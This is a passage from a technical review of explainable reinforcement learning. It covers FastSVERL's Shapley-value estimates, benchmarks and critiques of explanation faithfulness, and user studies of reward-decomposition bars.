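Nothing in this loss makes the credits add up to the right total, so FastSVERL afterwards shares any shortfall or excess equally among the features:

φᵢ = φ̂ᵢ + (1/n) [ v(F) − v(∅) − Σⱼ φ̂ⱼ ]

In the parliament example, the loss is smallest when each party gets 0.4, a total of 1.2. The correction subtracts a third of the extra 0.2 from each share, leaving the correct 1/3. The corrected values are exact Shapley values if the network is perfectly trained. Otherwise, their total is still correct, but individual values may be wrong, and a feature that had no effect can get credit.

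Explaining outcomes requires an extra network to evaluate the policy that each pair of state and subset defines. Beechey and Şimşek train a single value network for all pairs, with the explained state sₑ and the subset C as additional inputs. They offer two ways to train it.

On-policy training collects new experience. At each step, the program draws an explained state and a subset, and the agent acts as that pair requires. The network then learns from the reward and the next state:

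target for V(s | sₑ,C) = r + γ V(s′ | sₑ,C)

In a large environment, the agent will rarely be in the state the program drew, so few of the new steps will show the effect of hiding features.

Off-policy training reuses stored experience. The network learns a Q-value for each action, so it doesn't matter that the recorded action came from another policy:

target for Q(s,a | sₑ,C) = r + γ Q(s′,a′ | sₑ,C)

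Here the program draws a′ from the policy that the pair defines. The characteristic value is then the average of the Q-values in sₑ, weighted by each action's probability when only C is known.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that the behaviour and prediction methods give exact Shapley values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the lowest possible loss. They have no such proof for the outcome method, because its value network is trained like a DQN, and that training may not converge.

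### Accuracy where exact values exist

The smallest Mastermind game, Mastermind-222, has 8 features and 53 states, so Beechey and Şimşek could compare FastSVERL's estimates with exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome Shapley values. Errors in one network carried over to the next, so a Shapley model trained on approximate characteristic values was less accurate than one trained on exact values. Off-policy training converged faster than on-policy training.

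A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. That is as large as each feature's share would be if eight features split a 0.8 rise in return equally, so an error just under the threshold could still put features in the wrong order. Mastermind is also an easy test for the outcome method, because its states never recur and the correct answer depends only on ordinary Q-values and action probabilities. The method also reached a low error in a gridworld where the agent can stay in the same cell, but that world has only seven states.

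Beechey and Şimşek tested how the computation grows using Hypercube, a grid with n dimensions and l cells along each side, which has n features and lⁿ states. They counted the training updates needed to reduce the loss for behaviour explanations to 0.01. This count grew roughly as a power of the number of states when the number of features was fixed, but adding features made little difference when the number of states was fixed.

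They conclude that the amount of computation depends on the number of states rather than the number of features. This is better than doubling the work with every feature, but in practice an extra feature usually adds states. In a Hypercube three cells wide, each new dimension triples the number of states.

### What low losses in large games show

Beechey and Şimşek also trained FastSVERL on three much larger Mastermind games, with four-letter codes and four, five or six guesses. The results for behaviour, averaged over ten runs, were:

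| Game | Features | States (at least) | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model | Final loss, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0013 |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0010 |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0019 |

The number of updates hardly changed while the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold. Training on this scale is practical, and all the experiments ran on a desktop workstation with one graphics card.

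The low losses do not show that the explanations are accurate. Nobody can calculate the true Shapley values for these games, and the Shapley model's loss compares its output only with the characteristic model's estimates. If those estimates are wrong, the Shapley model is trained to explain the wrong values. The loss can also be above zero when the credits are exactly right. In the parliament example, the lowest possible loss is 0.1 because the parties' effects on the vote don't simply add up.

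The final loss of the Shapley model for outcomes rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. Returns also vary more in the larger games, so the higher loss does not necessarily mean that the explanations got worse. But the outcome characteristic model had no clear point of convergence, and Beechey and Şimşek stopped training it after as many updates as the agent had needed.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to check such an explanation by eye. The agent had guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and was about to guess CCCB. FastSVERL gave most of the credit for this choice to the second, third and fourth guesses, and almost none to the first. Beechey and Şimşek found this logical, though they warned against reading too much into it. They call the first guess redundant because the later guesses show that the code has one B and three Cs.

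But the first clue is needed to determine the code. The clues to the second, third and fourth guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the first clue rules out CCBC, because it shows that the C in third place was correct. The low credit could still be right, since with conditional removal the agent's later guesses may reveal the first clue. It could also be an approximation error, and there is no way to tell without exact values.

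### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL needs states that the explained policy visits. If the agent can't gather new ones, its stored experience comes partly from earlier policies that visited different states. Beechey and Şimşek try to correct for this with importance sampling, which gives each recorded step the weight

π(s,a) / π_old(s,a)

If the current policy takes the recorded action with probability 0.9 and the old policy took it with probability 0.3, the step gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3.

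In Mastermind-222, weighting the old data made the behaviour characteristic more accurate than using the old data unweighted, but less accurate than using new data. In the gridworld, the weights helped only when divided by their sum in each training batch. Without that step, they gave worse results than using no weights.

The theory behind these weights is weak. They compare the actions taken in a state, but the problem is how often each policy reaches that state. Suppose the old policy chose equally between two actions and the current one always takes the first. The weight is 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so it averages 1. The average is also 1 in any other state where the old policy had some chance of taking each action the current one takes. With enough data, the weights would therefore leave the mix of states unchanged. Their benefit in these experiments must have another cause,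 perhaps the limited number of recorded steps.

An engineer may also want explanations while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained a DQN agent and its prediction explanations together in Mastermind-222, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explanation updates for every update to the agent. With 1 or 2, the error in the explanations jumped when the agent suddenly improved, because they still described its earlier policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low. Keeping explanations current this way can take far more updates than training the agent.

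### Doing without the characteristic model

The characteristic model takes at least as much training as the Shapley model, and its errors carry over to the Shapley model. Beechey and Şimşek found that they could often leave it out. Wherever the Shapley model's loss contains v(C), they pick one random recorded state s′ that matches the explained state on the features in C, and use π(s′,a) instead. This single value is a poor estimate of the average v(C), but the errors cancel over many updates, and the loss still has its minimum at the true Shapley values.

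In Mastermind-222, this halved the total training time. The Shapley model converged before the standard method had finished training its characteristic model, and it was as accurate as one trained on exact characteristic values. The saving applies to explaining behaviour and predictions. For outcomes, most of the computation goes into training the value network, which this variant still needs.

The variant depends on finding recorded states that match. Twenty features with two values each have about a million combinations, so a memory of a million steps would hold about one state per combination if all were equally common. With continuous features, such as positions and speeds, exact matches almost never occur. If the only match for any known feature is the explained state itself, knowing one feature appears to reveal all the others. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all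 the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, which makes the explanation useless even though the calculation followed the formula.

A characteristic model can still produce estimates here, because a network generalises between similar states, but few recorded states are available to correct them. Images have the same problem, since a few known pixels may match only one recorded frame. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another network to generate plausible values for the missing features, which would bring back some of the computation that the single-sample variant removes. Marginal removal doesn't need matching states, but it may use states that cannot occur.

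## Tests of whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation that divides a Q-value into parts can be tested for three separate properties: whether the parts add up to the Q-value the agent used to choose the action, whether they correctly predict future rewards, and whether changing what a part refers to would change the action. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other two, although evidence for one property is often taken as evidence for the others.

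### Adding up, predicting and causing

HRA's component values in Cliffworld did not accurately predict future rewards, but they exposed the fault in its learning rule because they added up to exactly the action values that made the agent keep bumping into the wall. Accurate values would have been less useful, because the gold and treasure values for that move would have been about zero and would not have explained why the agent chose it.

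Whether the gold caused this behaviour depends on what someone changes. If an engineer deleted the gold component from the sum, the agent would probably move up and take the treasure, because the treasure is worth slightly more now than after a delay. If the engineer instead removed the gold from the grid, the agent's behaviour would not change at first. The agent observes only its own position, so it would keep expecting gold until further training corrected its values.

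Components that an engineer fits to a finished agent can have the opposite weakness. They may predict rewards well without adding up to the agent's own Q-value. Suppose the first imaginary car, with Q-values of 7.2 for swerving and 5.0 for driving straight on, misjudges both actions. An engineer runs it in a simulator and fits accurate component values:

| | Swerve | Straight on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
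| Fitted progress value | 7.0 | 8.8 | −1.8 |
| Fitted crash value | −0.9 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| Sum of fitted values | 6.1 | 6.4 | −0.3 |
| Car's own Q-value | 7.2 | 5.0 | +2.2 |
| Remainder | 1.1 | −1.4 | +2.5 |

The fitted values make driving straight on look slightly better, so they can't explain why the car swerved. The remainder is larger than the agent's whole preference for swerving, and showing it would warn the user that the explanation has missed the reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes reporting such a remainder in its definition of an inherently interpretable model.

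By the efficiency axiom, exact Shapley values always sum to the difference between the Q-value being explained and its baseline, even for a network with random weights. A method that picked one feature at random and gave it all the credit would also produce the correct total. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are right.

To test the shares, researchers change an input and see what happens. Madsen and colleagues, who work for the company Guide Labs, set two conditions for calling an attribution faithful. One is that it predicts the effect of a change to within some tolerance ξ:

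| Δ − Δ̂ | ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the observed change in the model's output and Δ̂ is the change the attribution implies. The other condition is that the model was trained on such altered inputs, since otherwise its output on them may be meaningless. Their own language model is trained on text with masked words, so it meets this condition by design. Few agents are trained with missing features, which weakens many of the tests below.

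### Deleting the features that rank highest

The most common test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the agent's action changes. Replacing the lowest-ranked features should make little difference.

In 2022, Milani and colleagues called for benchmarks with standard environments and metrics. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built one with six games and seven explanation methods. Their masking test sets features to zero and records how often the agent still takes the same action. Their noise test adds small random amounts to features and records how much the agent's output changes. Each score covers every possible number of altered features. On Lunar Lander, four of the methods scored as follows:

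| Method | Same action, top features masked (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features masked (higher is better) | Change, noise on top features (higher is better) | Change, noise on bottom features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 |

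The best of the seven methods depends on the test. TabularLIME, which fits a simple model to the agent's outputs on altered copies of the state, is best on both noise measures, while TabularSHAP is best on both masking measures.

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, which they call imprecise and short of theory. But the masking test also has a serious problem, because zero is a meaningful value for every feature in Lunar Lander. The pad is at coordinates (0, 0), and zeros for the other features mean that the rocket is upright, motionless and not touching the ground. Masking every feature with zeros therefore gives the agent the state of hovering perfectly over the pad instead of removing information about its state.

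TabularSHAP is also Xiong and colleagues' own method, and it explains the agent indirectly, by training an ensemble of decision trees to copy the agent's actions and then computing Shapley values for the trees. These values explain the agent only as well as the trees copy it, including in states new to both. For each method, Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by signed value and by absolute value and kept the better result. This scoring was generous to methods that produce negative values, because it gave them two chances to score well.

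The masking test can give distorted results when an agent strongly favors one action. In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For six of the seven methods, masking the features rated important left the action unchanged more often than masking those rated unimportant. Only TabularSHAP showed the expected order, with rates of unchanged actions of 0.331 for important features and 0.566 for unimportant ones.

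### Why reasonable tests disagree

Better engineering would not remove all such conflicts, because the tests measure different things. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Two of the criteria apply to an explanation that names a set of features, R. With s as the model's score for the output it chose:

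Sufficiency = s(all features) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness = s(all features) − s(everything except R)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the features it names nearly reproduce the output on their own, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the output drops sharply without them.

Suppose a car observes a barrier through both a camera and a radar, and also observes its own speed. Its probability of swerving is:

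| What the car observes | Probability of swerving |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9 |
| Camera only | 0.5 |
| Speed only | 0.2 |
| Everything except the camera | 0.9 |
| Everything except speed | 0.5 |

One explanation attributes the swerve to the camera and another attributes it to speed. The camera does better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, with 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 against 0.7 for speed. Speed does better on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better, with 0.4 against 0 for the camera. Both results are correct. The camera is more informative by itself, but the car can do without it because the radar detects the same barrier.

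The remaining criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number, φ. It draws random changes I to the input x and checks how well the numbers predict the effect:

Infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

The test's result depends on which changes to the input x the tester samples. Methods that describe the network's slope near x score better when the changes are small, while methods that describe what happens when a feature is removed score better when they are large.

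Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices, which must depend on how the explanation will be used. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. For an agent that controls a car, an engineer needs comprehensiveness to find out which sensor the car can't do without, but might prefer sufficiency when choosing a single reading to show the driver.

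### Hiding a feature for a whole episode

A feature might affect individual actions without affecting how well the agent performs overall. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether SHAP's ranking of features predicts how much return an agent loses without each feature. They used six simulated tasks with continuous actions: Lunar Lander and five walking or swimming robots.

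They used KernelSHAP to divide each action, rather than a Q-value, among the features. A feature's importance was its average absolute credit, scaled by how much each part of the action normally varies. They then ran the agent for 100 episodes with that feature fixed at its average value. If the ranking is informative, fixing a more important feature should lead to lower returns, so the correlation r between importance and return should be close to −1.

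| Task | Features | r |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 |

In Hopper, a one-legged robot collapsed whichever feature Engelhardt and colleagues hid, so the returns barely differed between features and the importance scores had almost no variation to predict. The hidden information was often replaceable, but the original agent had never learned to manage without it. When the researchers trained new agents without one feature, most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the full agent.

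This study compared SHAP's explanations of Hopper's behaviour with an outcome, so it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the robot's actions. A feature that changes an action only slightly can still make a robot fall over. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding a feature of low importance led to a fall in several tasks. They suspected that interactions between features also contributed, because hiding several features together often made the agent fail completely, even when hiding each one alone was harmless.

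Averages can also mislead. Without the angle of its front segment, the swimming robot did either very well or very badly, because it had to guess which side the segment was on and stopped moving when it guessed wrong.

Approximation error is unlikely to explain the weak correlations, because Engelhardt and colleagues used 1,000 background states for this test and found that as few as five gave usable SHAP values. Dividing the return itself among the features would have matched the explanation to the test, but they left that for later because it required too much computation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* has since presented a method that estimates such outcome explanations with less computation.

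### Randomising the network's weights

If an explanation reflects what an agent learned, it should change when the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the recomputed explanation looks much the same, it probably reflects the input or the network's architecture rather than its training. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in 2018.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studies neural networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the location that a gradient method ranked highest changed the decision in 47 to 49 per cent of steps when the networks had trained weights, but in only 12 to 27 per cent when the weights were random.

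Passing this check is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A method that reversed the sign of every Shapley value would also pass, because its values would still depend on the weights.

### Positions where the reason is known

When a problem is small enough, researchers can compare an explanation with a correct answer, as they did for component Q-values in Cliffworld and for FastSVERL's credits in a small version of Mastermind. These comparisons show whether a quantity was calculated accurately, but not whether it is the reason for the action.

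The reason for an agent's move is easier to identify in Connect Four, where players drop coloured pieces into a grid and the first to line up four wins. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) collected 500 positions in which an agent was at least 90 per cent sure of a winning move. They reasoned that the agent must have chosen the move because of the three pieces it would join to make four in a row, and counted how many of those three pieces each explanation method ranked in its top three.

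To avoid inputs the agent had never seen, they hid the colours of random pieces during training, but still showed which cells were occupied so that the agent could make legal moves. In a perfectly played game, an agent trained with up to half the colours hidden gave the highest probability to the best move on 39 of 41 turns, as often as an agent trained with full information.

Shapley values estimated by sampling orders found at least two of the three pieces in at least 75 per cent of positions. DeepSHAP, a crude approximation of Shapley values, did much better, and so did a simple gradient method. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference, since Wäldchen and colleagues used about 26,500 samples, which they calculated would bring each value within 0.01 of its target with 99 per cent probability.

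They traced the problem to the characteristic function. When more than half the colours were missing, the agent's output was often close to random. Its training rewarded good moves, and with so little information there may be no good move to learn. The Shapley formula averaged these outputs with the meaningful ones. Restricting the calculation to cases with at least half the colours visible gave better results. So an accurate Shapley value can be a poor explanation if the characteristic function is poor.

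Wäldchen and colleagues suggested Q-learning as a remedy, because a Q-value is still well defined when the agent has little information. For example, an agent that knows almost nothing about the board can still estimate its chance of winning as even. FastSVERL's separate characteristic model is another possible remedy.

They also compared the explanation methods in games, with 1,000 games for each pair of methods. Before each turn, a method explained the move the agent would make with full information and revealed the half of the colours it ranked highest. The agent then chose its move using only those colours. DeepSHAP tied for best with guided backpropagation, an adaptation of the gradient method, and with a method that searches directly for pieces that preserve the agent's decision.

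Winning such games doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The search method often selected pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason, and it did worse at identifying the winning line. A selection of pieces can act as a hint about the move, like the punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The test with winning lines also assumes that the agent's reason is the one a person would give, but a network could recognise a winning position from some other pattern.

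### Changing the game itself

With a simulator, researchers can change the situation itself and generate the matching observation, which avoids the impossible states that masking creates. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used this approach in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

They first reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them relied on saliency maps for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned. Only three had further experimental support. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

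Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations on agents that played Atari games. In Breakout, players bounce a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, and a well-known explanation is that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the direction. The tunnel was still there, so the agent's response depended on the tunnel's position.

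In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the agent's play by different amounts, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do harm.

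The last explanation was that the agent pays more attention to enemies as they get closer. People watching the saliency maps thought they could see this, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between the enemies' distance and their saliency. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

These results cast doubt on people's interpretations of the maps more than on the maps. A map can correctly describe how a network responds to one image even if the general rule someone infers from it is false. The same risk applies to Shapley values and component Q-values. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses and stating each one in full: which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow.

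Xiong and colleagues describe a case from the game company NetEase where a change of this kind supported an explanation. Computer-controlled fighters in *Naraka: Bladepoint* attacked twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack once. Shapley values attributed this to an input marking the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced the input to a programming error that kept the game from registering that a fighter was still on the ground after attacking. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the expert sequence. This is a single success that the developers chose to report, and an engineer might have found the error by reading the input directly. But the fix tested whether the input caused the extra attack, which a deletion score tests only indirectly.

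### Rebuilding the agent from simpler rules

If an explanation captures how an agent decides, someone should be able to rebuild the agent from it. Qian and colleagues recorded the states trained agents visited and the actions they took, then fitted simple policies to these records using decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. They also calculated SHAP values for the same states.

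In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision trees earned almost exactly the same return as the original DQN agent and as an agent trained with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they earned 98.9 and 102.7 per cent. Results on Lunar Lander were far less even. The table also includes an agent trained with A2C, an actor-critic method:

| Original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
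|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The failure of linear regression is no surprise, because it treats action labels as quantities.

The DQN row shows why return is a poor measure of faithfulness. A copy that earns almost twice as much as the original must be acting differently. The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0 per cent of states, compared with 73.0 per cent for the logistic policy, yet the tree earned less than half the original return. Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent, but agreement matters more for explaining it.

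None of these scores supports the SHAP values, which were not used to fit the simple policies. A fairer test would be to fit a tree using only the features that SHAP ranks highest and compare it with trees that use the same number of randomly chosen features. In the Atari games, the features are also 16 unnamed numbers that a network extracts from the screen, so even a tree that copied the agent perfectly would explain its actions only through conditions such as feature 13 being above 0.81.

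Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people each answered four questions about Ms. Pac-Man, using a decision tree to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. This design tests whether people can follow a tree but not whether the tree matches the agent, because the tree's own output counts as the right answer. The questions also list values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree begins by checking feature 13, so nobody could follow it from those values alone.

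### Objections to Shapley values themselves

Some critics argue that Shapley values would be poor explanations even if they were calculated exactly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that every way of removing features causes problems. They cited the impossible inputs and the credit for ignored features described earlier, and also pointed out that under conditional removal, adding a redundant feature can change the credits of features the model uses.

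Suppose a car's Q-value is the sum of its speed and its distance from a barrier, which are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, each gets a credit of ½. If the car has a second speedometer that its program ignores, conditional removal gives each speedometer ¼ and distance still gets ½. Distance now seems twice as important as the speedometer the car uses, although the program hasn't changed.

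The usual reply is that each kind of removal suits a different question, so the user has to choose one and say which. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Stating the assumptions makes such disagreements easier to understand, but doesn't settle which explanation an engineer should act on.

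Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more credit than relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the model's output. Choosing a different way to remove features doesn't solve this problem.

This can happen with a Q-value. A delivery robot is deciding whether to drive to a shop, and its Q-value for going there depends on two independent features:

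| | In stock | Out of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Shop open | 4 | 0 |
| Shop closed | 1 | 1 |

All four states are equally common, so the average is 1.5. Suppose the shop is closed and the item is out of stock. The closure alone guarantees a Q-value of 1, and stock makes no difference. But the Shapley values are:

φ_closed = ½ (1 − 1.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0

φ_stock = ½ (0.5 − 1.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = −0.5

The explanation assigns all the attribution to a feature that has no effect on the Q-value and none to the feature that determines it. Conditional and marginal removal give the same result here because the features are independent.

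A defender can reply that these numbers correctly measure what Shapley values are meant to measure. An observer who learns only that the item is out of stock should lower their estimate by 1. One who learns of the closure should lower it by 0.5 if they know nothing else, but raise it by 0.5 if they already know about the stock, so the two effects cancel. The numbers mislead only readers who want to know what determined the value in this state. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but many users will want to know that.

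One can keep Shapley's formula and change the characteristic function. If v(C) is 1 when the known features guarantee the Q-value and 0 otherwise, the closure gets a credit of 1 and stock gets 0. But these credits no longer show how much a feature raises or lowers the Q-value. Checking a guarantee also means considering every possible value of the unknown features, which is hard when the Q-function is a deep network.

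A more practical remedy for impossible inputs is to train the agent with missing features from the start, as Wäldchen and colleagues did, but this made their agent play worse. Against a standard search program that simulated 1,000 games before each move, the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66 per cent of its games, compared with 94 per cent for the agent that always saw the whole board.

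## What people learn from these explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use if readers misunderstand it, so several research groups have shown explanations of agents to people without AI training and tested what they learned. Most of these studies present component Q-values as reward bars, a chart with one bar per component.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study with 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack one of the objects around it, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. The agent had six reward components, including damage to enemy forts and to friendly forts.

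Participants worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they saw the map, predicted which object the agent would attack, gave a reason, and then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation, one got reward bars, one got saliency maps, and one got both. The saliency maps showed how much a Q-value changed when the researchers altered an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy.

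At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored each description on four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added points for subtler observations and took points off for mistakes. The main results were:

| Comparison of description scores | F statistic | p |
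|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 3.00 | 0.086 |

The group with both explanations scored about 23 points higher than the group with none, judging by the variances in the later journal version. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. Anderson and colleagues don't report a test comparing both explanations with reward bars alone, so the results don't show that both are better.

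The scoring may also have favoured reward bars. The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and gave 25 points for recognising that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen reward bars. Some of those 36 may have learned this from the introduction rather than from the agent's decisions.

Better evidence comes from a fault in the agent that the researchers called paranoia. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy, although it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. The researchers traced this to SARSA, whose values still reflected the agent's random attacks on friends during exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues had warned of this distortion, which hardly appeared in Cliffworld.

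Of the 62 participants who saw reward bars, eight noticed the agent's paranoia and the other 54 didn't mention it. None of the participants without the bars noticed it. If the bars made no difference, all eight would come from the group that saw them less than 1 per cent of the time.

### The cost of more information

Explanations didn't consistently help people predict the agent's next action. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. At four others, at least three quarters of the people without an explanation were right. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one such decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong.

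The journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), describes three decisions where reward bars did seem to help. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had no other enemy to attack, but many participants expected it to protect its friends from the tanks. The two groups that saw reward bars predicted these choices better than the two that didn't. The researchers found this pattern by looking through the results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

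Reward bars also changed how people made predictions. People who saw only reward bars cited the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 for people who saw no explanation. Those who saw the bars often imagined the next set and worked out the agent's action from that. This strategy is reasonable, but Anderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bars improved predictions overall.

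In a standard workload questionnaire after the task, participants who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. One participant in that group wrote that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

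This overload may have come from the number of saliency maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation. The group with both kinds could look at four rows of maps, while the saliency group had only one. The journal version acknowledges this difference, which also makes it harder to tell why the group with both gave better descriptions.

### Working out what the agent prefers

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined reward bars with summaries of an agent's behaviour. They made some summaries with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. For comparison, they made others from randomly sampled states, which mostly show typical behaviour. Each participant saw one kind of summary, with or without reward bars.

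Given two types of reward, the participants had to infer which one each agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. One experiment, with 127 people after exclusions, used a simulated highway where agents earned rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. An agent named Fast and Furious, for example, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. The other experiment, with 159 people, used versions of Ms. Pac-Man that favoured normal pills, power pills or ghosts.

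Reward bars improved people's answers in both games, whichever summary they saw. On the highway, each group with reward bars did better than each group without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. In Ms. Pac-Man, all four comparisons gave p < 0.001. HIGHLIGHTS summaries improved the answers of people without reward bars in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. They made no significant overall difference for people with reward bars.

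HIGHLIGHTS may still help when two preferences are close. For Fast and Furious, people had to tell a reward of 8 from a reward of 5:

| Summary | Correct without reward bars | Correct with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical states | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two groups with reward bars overlap widely, so the difference between 44 and 55 per cent could be chance. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so even the best group was far from reliable.

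People with the bars saw still images, because a bar chart describes only one moment, while people without them watched short videos. The bars may therefore help more than these figures suggest, since people who had them lacked the video. Or still images may suit the task better than video, which could explain some of the measured benefit.

### What HRA means for this result

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, updating each component separately. They describe reward decomposition as faithful because the agent learns the component values during training and uses them to decide. It is faithful in the sense that the agent chooses actions by adding up the numbers in the bars, but, as in Cliffworld, those numbers may be poor forecasts of reward. For example, an agent could have a tall bar for changing lanes and then spend its time keeping right.

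An HRA agent earned about as much reward on the highway as an ordinary agent, but this comparison doesn't test the separate components. Each crash reduced the highway agents' reward by 3 points, but crashes had no separate bar in the chart. Participants therefore could not tell from the chart whether an agent had slowed down to avoid a crash.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the points for each item did not show what an agent preferred, partly because the maze contains so many normal pills. The researchers therefore based the correct answers about each agent's preferences on its actions and Q-values. The bars displayed those same Q-values, so the result shows that people could read the chart, but it is weaker evidence that the chart helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The highway result doesn't have this problem because the researchers set the preferences there through the rewards.

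### Adding a video of the alternative

In later work on the highway game, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired reward bars with videos. Their method, COViz, shows what the agent did next to what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual for seven steps. In one study, each of 115 people saw a single kind of explanation. In the other, 49 people saw all three kinds. The average shares of correct answers about the agents' preferences were:

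| Explanation | One kind per person | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Reward bars and COViz videos | 64% | 63% |

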